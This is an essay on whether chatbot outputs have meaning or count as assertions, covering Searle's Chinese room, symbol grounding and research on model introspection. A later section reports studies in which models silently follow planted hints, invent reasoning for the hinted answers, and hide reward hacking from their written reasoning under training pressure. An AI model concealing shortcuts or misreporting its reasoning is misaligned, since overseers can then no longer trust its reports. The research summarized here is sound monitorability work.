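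Defenders of machine-written text answer that for many purposes only its accuracy matters. Suppose one post contains a number that refutes a mathematical conjecture, and another contains Vietnam War veterans' accounts of abuses they witnessed. If both turn out to be machine-generated, the number is as valuable as before, because anyone can check it, but the accounts are worthless as testimony. A person can also supply the testimony that machine-written text lacks, for example by comparing a machine's summary with the original document and then writing that the summary is accurate.

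The origin of a text matters most when readers cannot check the content. Even then, they may only need to know how accurate the source has been, and a source can be accurate without having a mind. The critics' case for a human author is stronger when the text reports an experience or when readers need someone to hold responsible for it.

People regularly learn from things that give no testimony. Almotahari uses the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can tell things. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, if passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that passengers take the employee's word but may rely on the computer as they would on a clock.

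A chatbot is harder to use as an instrument than a clock or a thermometer. A thermometer measures one thing, and its maker can test it across its whole range. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in the same fluent style, so a good record on capital cities is little evidence of its accuracy on crop rotation. The wording of a question can also change the answer, for example when a system tends to answer "yes" to whatever the user suggests. Users can test for this by asking again without suggesting an answer, just as they might check that an empty kitchen scale reads zero.

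With these precautions, a reader can learn from Claude that Madrid is the capital of Spain even if Claude has asserted nothing. If the output includes a link to a Spanish government page, the reader can rely on the government's testimony instead. If the reader then tells a friend that Madrid is the capital, without mentioning Claude, the reader has made an ordinary assertion and is responsible for its truth.

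## Simulated understanding and real understanding

Claude may not understand the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which is one reason to doubt that it asserts anything. John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding. The argument concerns what goes on in the machine, so it leaves open whether the machine's output has meaning.

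### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used as his example the story programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one that is burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer that he did not. The story never mentions this, but the program stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

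Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the characters only by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the characters he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. People also pass him stories in English with questions in English, and he answers these questions in the ordinary way.

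Both sets of answers are equally good to a reader outside. But Searle understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones, even though he does everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program would do. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either. He can follow some German, so he accepts that understanding comes in degrees, but he says the computer has none.

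In 1984 Searle restated the argument with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantic content nor enough for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor enough for them.

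"Formal" means that a program specifies what to do with symbols according to their shape, regardless of what they stand for. The room is meant to support premise 3. Searle concluded only that nothing could understand solely because it runs the right program. This is narrower than the claim that machines cannot think, since he held that brains are machines that think and allowed that an artificial device, or a Martian made of different stuff, might understand too.

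### Three replies

According to the systems reply, the whole system in the room understands Chinese. Searle is only one part of that system, like the processor in a computer, and the other parts include the rule book, the stored characters and the scrap paper. This is an objection to the support for premise 3, since Searle's failure to understand does not show that nothing in the room understands.

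Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which character stood for a hamburger. He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough, his stomach might count as understanding something, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

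The memory trick relies on the assumption that if anything inside a person understands Chinese, that person does. The philosopher David Cole questions this. Suppose someone outside writes "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" in Chinese. The answers will not give Searle's height or his breakfast. Cole argues that any understanding behind them belongs to someone else, with different memories and opinions, whom the running program has created. Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule this out, though good answers don't prove it. Cole's questions also matter for quotation. If a note from the room gives the writer's height as 150 cm, it would be wrong to report that Searle said he was 150 cm tall, even though the note is in his handwriting.

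The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. People who give this reply can accept all three premises, but they dispute how far the conclusion reaches, because a robot is more than a program. Searle answered that the camera would only send him more characters. He would not know that they came from a camera, or that some of the characters he handed out moved the robot's legs. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection with the world, and that some other kind might be the right one.

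In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the sequence of nerve firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. This reply rejects premise 3 because it holds that such a program, though formal, is enough for understanding. Searle responded by imagining that he operates water pipes instead of handling Chinese characters. Each connection in the plumbing stands for one in the brain, and he opens and closes valves according to the rule book until Chinese answers come out. He thought it obvious that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

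The argument now depends on a feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland warned against trusting such feelings. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. They also pointed out that no single nerve cell in an English speaker's brain understands English.

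The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out an odd consequence of Searle's view. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one by one with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. She goes on talking as before, but if Searle is right, at some stage she stops meaning anything by it. A journalist who interviewed her every week could not tell when to stop writing "she said" in the full sense.

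None of the three replies challenges premise 2. Dennett and Haugeland come closest when they question whether human mental states have a special, original kind of content.

### Storms, sums and diamonds

Searle also gives an argument that does not depend on the Chinese room. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, so he asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

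The comparison works less well for arithmetic. A simulated storm doesn't get anything wet, but a laptop program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 produces 12, and a shopkeeper can correctly charge a customer that amount. This would not have persuaded Searle, who wrote that a computer that prints "4" after "2 plus 2 equals?" has no idea that "4" means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI, Searle's term, as the view that even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. The American philosopher Fred Dretske likewise held that adding machines do not add, and that we use them to add.

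Even if they are right, the simulation has produced a real sum, though it may not have done what a person who understands numbers does. The same is true of text. A sentence about Madrid on a screen can be read and checked against an atlas, whatever produced it. The storm argument is therefore no reason to think that simulated conversation contains only simulated sentences.

Whether a simulation of something is the real thing depends on what is being simulated. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a simulation of X is an X if being an X depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, regardless of what they are made of. Adding two numbers seems to meet this condition, but a storm does not because it needs water and wind.

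Chalmers also wrote a parody of the argument, in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a recipe on paper with the baking, and a program likewise does nothing until a computer runs it. Searle had an answer, which was that a recipe calls for flour, whereas a program can run on silicon, water pipes or, in an example he took from Joseph Weizenbaum, toilet paper and small stones. But this difference counts against the parody only if understanding depends on the material, as crumbliness does.

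John Haugeland compared artificial minds with two kinds of artificial diamond. An imitation diamond, made of glass for instance, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory, but it is a real diamond because it is a crystal of carbon. Searle could accept the comparison, since he thought people might one day build something that understands. The disagreement is about what something must have in order to really understand, as a real diamond must be made of carbon.

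For Chalmers, real understanding would depend on the organisation of the system. For Searle, it depends on whatever gives the brain its causal powers, and he compared understanding with lactation and photosynthesis, which no simulation can perform. Dretske thought genuine beliefs need a history of natural selection or learning. He compared the states of most machines to counterfeit money, which can match real money perfectly and still be worthless because of where it came from. His requirement rules out an adding machine, but a system that learns might meet it.

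People don't agree on what understanding is, as chemists agree on what a diamond is, so anyone who compares it to a simulated rainstorm or a simulated sum is assuming an answer to the question the comparison is meant to settle. There may also be no single answer. The ability to explain a sentence, draw conclusions from it and notice what contradicts it seems to depend on how a system is organised. The conscious experience of grasping a sentence, which Searle stressed more in his later work, may depend on the brain's chemistry. Someone who writes that ChatGPT "understood the question" usually means only the ability.

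### A machine that looks up its answers

If understanding is an ability, we might judge whether a machine has it only by what the machine does. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer that can pass for a human in typed conversation should count as intelligent. Rapaport (2025) notes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that people who believe language models have passed this test still disagree about what that shows. Some infer that the models are intelligent, and others deny it for Searle's reasons.

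The American philosopher Ned Block gave a different reason for doubt in 1981, using an idea that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two pioneers of computing, had suggested in 1956. In a conversation of limited length, there are only finitely many sensible things a person could type first, finitely many sensible replies to each, and so on. Block imagined that programmers had gone through all these conversations in advance and stored a good reply for every point in each of them. The machine would find the conversation so far in this table and print the stored reply. It could talk about any subject as well as a person, but Block thought it obvious that it would have no intelligence, because all the intelligence would have gone into writing the table.

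Block's conclusion is weaker than Searle's. Block argued that some ways of producing good conversation do not involve intelligence, so the internal workings matter. He did not argue that every program lacks intelligence.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if a user had only 1,000 things to type at each turn, a table for ten turns would need about 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, replies. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has somewhat more than 10¹¹ adjustable numbers (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). A system of that size cannot store a separate answer for every conversation, so when it copes with questions nobody has asked before, it must be working out many of the answers in some way. Behaviour is therefore better evidence about actual machines than about Block's imaginary one. It does not show whether this working out amounts to understanding, which is one reason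 researchers also study what happens inside the models.

The table's replies would be meaningful, because a programmer wrote each one for its place in a conversation. If the table printed "Madrid is the capital of Spain", a reporter could quote the sentence as the programmer's words, much as one quotes a recorded announcement.

### Learning words from words

Block's programmers have seen hamburgers and can put what they know into the table, but a language model that learns only from text has never seen one. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty for older kinds of AI in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. The problem is how the symbols in a machine could be about anything unless a person interprets them. In his example, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese, where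 every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad's solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations, such as records of the shapes that objects project onto a camera or an eye.

In 2020 Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller restated the problem as a new thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut, for example, and does not know that any signal stands for one.

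Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. The octopus story therefore no longer works as a forecast of what text-trained systems would be unable to do. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the two people might never notice the change, yet the octopus still seems to have no idea what it is writing about.

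The octopus's messages can still have meaning. It learned its signals from two people who used them to write English, so on the copying account "coconut" in its messages means coconut. It is harder to say whether anything inside the octopus is about coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask this about language models. Because these models compute with vectors, they call it the vector grounding problem. They find that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections, which they illustrate with the word "dog":

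| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with |
|---|---|
| referential | dogs |
| sensorimotor | images and other sensory representations of dogs |
| relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| communicative | what another speaker means by "dog" |
| epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

In their view, only referential grounding connects words to the world, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another. Harnad's solution is one of these, since a picture of a dog in a machine's memory also needs something to make it a picture of a dog.

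They support this with a thought experiment about brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. Engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its representation of the word "football" would be richly connected to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. But the network would never have kicked a ball. Like a language model, it would have learned from records of other people's lives, though much fuller ones.

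The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal connection, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but that is not its function, so it cannot misrepresent anything. Certain nerve cells in the visual system meet both, because evolution selected them for detecting edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

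Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on other people in the same way. For the second condition, the paper relies mainly on the later training in which developers reward true answers. If an internal state survives this training because it carries information about Spain and so helps the model output "Madrid", carrying that information is its function. When the model outputs "Barcelona", something in it has failed to perform its function.

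The weak point is the reward, because raters' scores need not follow the truth. Training might then select states for tracking what raters will accept. Raters will know the capital of Spain, but they may accept a wrong answer about an obscure date. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a function does not require accuracy, since a prey animal's alarm system can represent predators even if most of its alarms are false. A state can therefore have the function of tracking the truth and still often fail, but this does not show that training selected for truth rather than approval. Their case is stronger where the reward depends directly on the facts, as when software checks whether a program runs.

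Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that the account is only one more description, because language can produce concepts about grounding but those concepts are not grounding. This objection sets too high a standard for a theory. A textbook can describe digestion in words without digesting anything. Similarly, the model must have the right connection with Madrid, but the theory only has to describe that connection correctly.

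*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether grounding has to be referential. It draws on William Rapaport, who has long argued that a system can understand by linking words to concepts that are just more symbols inside it. If he is right, premise 3 of Searle's argument is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the premise, because they think content comes from causes and history, not from syntax alone. Their objection to purely internal accounts is that indefinitely many networks of symbols are internally consistent, so something outside the networks must settle which one fits our world.

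In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system's internal states can have content even if the system doesn't understand language and isn't conscious. So even if something in Claude is about Madrid, Searle could still be right that Claude understands nothing.

### Images and actions

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the grounding problem. A model that receives pictures may learn only about patterns of pixels if nothing in its training depends on what the pictures show. A language model that sends written commands to a separate robot controller gains no new connection with the world just because the robot moves.

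They think the case is different for newer vision-language-action models, which include Gemini Robotics from Google and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these models on a combination of images, words, the robot's joint positions, and sequences of movements. Some internal states survive the training because they help the robot choose movements that succeed. If a state helps the robot pick up a cup, for example, success depends on where the cup is, not on a rater's opinion.

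In Searle's version of the robot, the rule book was complete before he entered the room, and nothing the robot did changed it. Searle could reply that training only produces a better rule book. But when Fodor suggested that the right causal connection might exist, he had no example of one. A system whose inner states depend on what happened when it reached for things is at least a possible example.

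Such training also affects what readers can learn from a report. If a robot with a camera outputs "The cup is on the table", the output may depend on the cup in front of it, and anyone who doubts the output can have the robot look again. If a chatbot without a camera gives the same answer to a typed question, the word "cup" may have the same meaning, but nothing connects the answer to that particular cup unless the user has described it.

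### Quoting the room

Searle's room can supply three of the four combinations of text and understanding, and Putnam's ant supplies the other.

| | The source understands | The source does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| The text has meaning | Searle's answers in English | Searle's answers in Chinese |
| The text has no meaning | a scribble Searle makes to test his pen | the ant's trail |

Searle's English answers can be reported in the ordinary way. If he reads the story about the burnt hamburger and writes "No, he did not eat it", a reporter can write that Searle said the man had not eaten the hamburger, because the sentence has that meaning and Searle meant it.

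Suppose Searle hands out the same answer in Chinese. A reporter who reads Chinese can truthfully write that the note said the man had not eaten the hamburger. Writing "Searle said that the man had not eaten the hamburger" would mislead readers, since Searle could honestly deny having heard of any such man. Yet nobody outside the room would call the note gibberish. The people who wrote the rules knew Chinese and designed them to produce correct answers, so the note has its meaning even though Searle doesn't understand what he wrote.

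Hattiangadi and Schoubye could explain this by the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, but a chatbot's developers do not plan its answers in that way. So the room does not prove that a chatbot's text is meaningful. It does show that even if Claude does not understand its sentence about Madrid, that alone does not make the sentence meaningless. An argument that the sentence is meaningless also has to rule out copying and convention as sources of its meaning.

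Searle understands English very well, but his scribble has no content, so the reporter has nothing to put after "Searle said that". If a chatbot that normally gives sensible answers breaks down and outputs a jumble of fragments, the reporter again has no claim to pass on, however much the system understands. The ant's trail also makes no claim, and it has no understanding behind it either.

If researchers established that Claude understands English, its ordinary answers would move from the right-hand column of the table to the left, but it would not follow that Claude meant all of them. Someone who tests a microphone with a sentence about Chad can understand it without telling anyone anything, and a court interpreter can understand and translate a defendant's confession without confessing. The same would be true of a chatbot translating a letter, writing a villain's lines for a short story,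 or repeating a sentence at a user's request. A speaker who understands the words can also misspeak, as Bush did when he said "Iraq".

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that, because language models have such an unusual history, the contents of their internal states are partly or wholly "alien", tracking features of the world that help with prediction or reward but match no human concept. A model might then have some understanding of its own without representing what "Madrid is the capital of Spain" expresses in English. In that case, "Claude said that Madrid is the capital of Spain" could still be accurate as a report of the sentence, but "Claude thinks that Madrid is the capital of Spain" would be at best a rough translation of Claude's internal state.

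## Evidence on whether a model's words report its internal processing

A chatbot can usually produce an explanation of how it reached an answer. The explanation may come from the processing it describes, or it may only resemble explanations that people have written. Which of these is true bears on whether the system means what it outputs. If "I chose the quieter machine" would have appeared regardless of what happened inside the system, it is hard to see the sentence as expressing anything of the system's own.

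*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) sets two requirements for a self-report. The report is faithful if it matches what the system does, and grounded if the process it describes helps to cause the report. A waiter who tells every table, every night, that the kitchen is busy gives a faithful report on busy nights, but never a grounded one. Researchers can check faithfulness by comparing a system's words with its behaviour, but they have to interfere with its internal processing to check grounding.

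### Preferences that no text stated

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model whose internal numbers anyone can download, to choose products for a hundred fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers gave each character five random weights, p₁ to p₅, and scored each product like this:

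U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the product's value on attribute *i*, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range. The model learned to pick the product with the higher score, but no training text stated the weights. They were random, so the model could not work them out from common sense. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model for the weights and compared its answers with the weights they had inferred from its choices.

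The model already chose well early in training. The weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its choices. By then, the information about preferences also appeared five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that it had moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use it. Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, support this. That model could not report its weights accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

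They then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported faithfully. For every model, they estimated how much each part of what it had newly learned contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the others, so the faithful reports shared more of their causes with the choices they described.

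This is good evidence that a model's words can come from the state they describe, at least in a narrow task with numerical answers. But fluent self-reports can also be badly wrong. After training on all layers, the smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, chose well, yet their reported weights tended to run opposite to their choices. It is also unclear whether a faithful report in this task is about the model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in an earlier version of the experiment, the reports may have drawn on stored knowledge rather than on monitoring of the choice. The model may have learned that Samsa dislikes noise much as it learned that Madrid is in Spain.

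### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that the model's explanation did not match its internal processing. One path through the network estimated the approximate sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model output the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

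According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, even for short questions, so it cannot completely rule out a carrying step elsewhere. Still, the steps it found were enough to explain the answer, and they did not match the model's description.

The answer "95" depended on the right internal states, but the explanation apparently did not. The link between a model's words and its processing can therefore differ from one sentence to the next in the same conversation. The explanation correctly described how to add but not what Claude had just done, so a reporter could accurately write that Claude said it had carried the 1, but not that it had done so.

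The steps a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, not just explain it. For example, the answer to an addition problem may depend on the model having first written "carry the 1".

### Hints that go unmentioned

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this text includes what influenced the answer, researchers give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

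Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran this test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly without help. The simple hint gave the wrong answer in the data surrounding the question. They measured silent hint-following as

Δ = (share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it) − (share that pick the same option with no hint)

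All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, but Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, which required solving a sum or a puzzle, silent following fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning nearly always mentioned them.

Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their working even for puzzles they could solve without it. This complicates the explanation that a model writes out its working because it cannot do all the steps in a single pass through the network. The researchers also could not tell whether a model that ignored a complex hint had failed to decode it or had become less likely to use it once it reasoned in words.

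These rates depend heavily on the model and the hint. In the best-known earlier experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open models in 41,832 runs and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence on its answer also depends on where the model encountered the information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave fifteen open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics. The same evidence appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool. When an answer followed the user's preference, all fifteen models' reasoning was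 more likely to include a stated decision to tailor it if the evidence was in the message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Another language model judged the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern.

Omitting an influence is a weaker failure than the false account of carrying the 1. Someone who explains why Madrid is the capital of Spain need not mention the teacher who first told them, and everything in the explanation can still be true. A model's reasoning misdescribes how the answer was reached only if it presents the answer as coming from somewhere else. Dhoot and colleagues found reasoning that did this and reasoning that did not when they compared training stages of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example answers, the model often reached the correct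 answer in its reasoning, noted that the hint disagreed, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

### Training that acts on the reasoning

Training can also directly weaken the link between a model's words and its internal processing. Google analysed reward hacking in an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

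Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the best evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

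After this training, reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts was therefore weaker evidence than before that the model had taken none. The meaning of the word "shortcut" had not changed, and at the end of training the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts.

A penalty with a different purpose can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. The penalty discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour, so a plausible explanation is that this kind of reasoning looked more like what the model had written before.

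### Injected concepts

In hint tests, the researchers know what influenced the answer because they put it in the text. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried putting it inside the model instead. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method. Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a concept such as "bread" and for neutral text. The difference gives a vector for the concept, which they add to the activations during a new conversation:

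v = a(concept) − a(neutral), then h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Researchers tell the model that they may inject "thoughts", then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. In one case it immediately described an injected thought related to "all caps", before it had written anything about capitals from which it could have inferred the answer.

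Later experiments suggest that noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of the trials with coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

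Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If the injected concept guided the answers, wrong answers should at least be related to it. When a model outputs "bread" after an injection of "bread", the injection may only have made that word more probable. The models also named the concept correctly much less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began.

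Injection also produced some obviously false reports. At one setting, 29% of trials produced a claim that Qwen felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% produced a yes to the question of whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The question about Qwen's own injected thoughts produced more yeses than either, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole result. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

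*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injections. Some internal features promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress this default and allow a "yes". Before its chatbot training, Gemma reported an injection in about 42% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. OLMo 3.1 began to distinguish the two kinds of trial after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The same stage made the related model OLMo 3 less open about hints, so one kind of self-report can apparently improve while another gets worse.

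A model's denials may also be wrong. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied an injection even when its middle layers contained a clear signal of one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its reports therefore depended on its internal state, but only when the surrounding text favoured them.

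### Detecting something unusual

Singh and colleagues question what these reports are about. In the original design, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true in exactly the same trials. So they added trials in which nobody altered the activations, but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, but often classified the new trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

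Someone who feels dizzy can report it correctly without being able to tell whether a drink or a fairground ride caused it. If they say "Somebody spiked my drink", the dizziness has led to the report, but they are claiming more than the dizziness can support. The models' reports may be grounded in their internal states in the same limited way. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from the original experiment, and they accept that developers could probably train models to separate the two cases.

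They also argue that even perfect accuracy would not be enough. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold could detect injections reliably, but nothing in it would represent its own states as states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tries to answer this objection. The experimenters kept the visible text the same, injected a concept at different positions in it, and asked the model where the injection was. They found one component that influenced whether the model reported an injection and another that influenced which position it gave. The study interprets this as a functional form of self-monitoring, since the model processes information about its state before an answer appears. But the threshold program could also have a second part that prints the position of the highest number, so finding two components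 may not satisfy a skeptic.

Experiments without injection have also had mixed results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did this better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models'.

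### Shoppers and stockings

People also give sincere but false accounts of their own processing, which psychologists call confabulation. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in 1977 in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

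The study shows that position affected the group's choices, but not which shoppers would have chosen differently if the order had changed. The tests with hints have the same limitation. Lederman and Mahowald see a closer parallel with injected concepts, because on Nisbett and Wilson's account, people can notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

A shopper who says "I chose this pair because the knit is finer" when the knit is the same says something false, but the shopper means it, and the sentence has its ordinary English meaning. So Claude's false explanation of how it added 36 and 59 does not show that its words were meaningless, or even that Claude did not mean them. A stronger reason for doubt would be evidence that no internal state with the relevant content led to the words.

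A faithful report does not settle the matter either. Suppose an engineer replaces the sentence in the threshold program with the string "XQ7". The string appears exactly when someone has altered the activations, so it has natural meaning, but it is not thereby a statement in any language. If the program prints an English sentence instead, the sentence's English meaning comes from the engineer or from convention, not from the detector's accuracy.

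Faithful reports are more relevant to whether the system means its words. In the Samsa experiment, information about Samsa's preferences influenced both the model's choices and its report, which is something like the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects that such findings concern only causes and are consistent with a system that completes text in a statistically coherent way, given its internal state. But a shopper's remarks also depend on internal states, so the objection needs a further reason to think that the model's states do not represent anything.

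## Attributing beliefs and intentions to a system

When the same internal state leads both to a model's choices and to its description of them, a reporter may want to go beyond "Claude said that Madrid is the capital of Spain" and write that Claude believes this or meant it. Saying something doesn't imply believing or meaning it, even for people. A liar says things without believing them, and Bush said "Iraq" without meaning it. A belief also has to do more than produce one sentence. Someone who believes that Madrid is the capital will expect to find the Spanish parliament there, and will suspect a mistake if a map marks Barcelona as the capital.

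### Metaphor and the intentional stance

Searle held that tools have intentionality only in a metaphorical sense. He noted that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, a metaphor that misleads nobody. He was partly answering John McCarthy, who had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle argued that a theory of belief should explain what distinguishes people, who have beliefs, from thermostats, which don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to both has failed.

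Anyone can replace a metaphor about an automatic door with a literal description: someone breaks a beam of light and a motor starts. For a chatbot, the literal description is a list of billions of multiplications, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. This makes the word "belief" much harder to give up, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot has beliefs.

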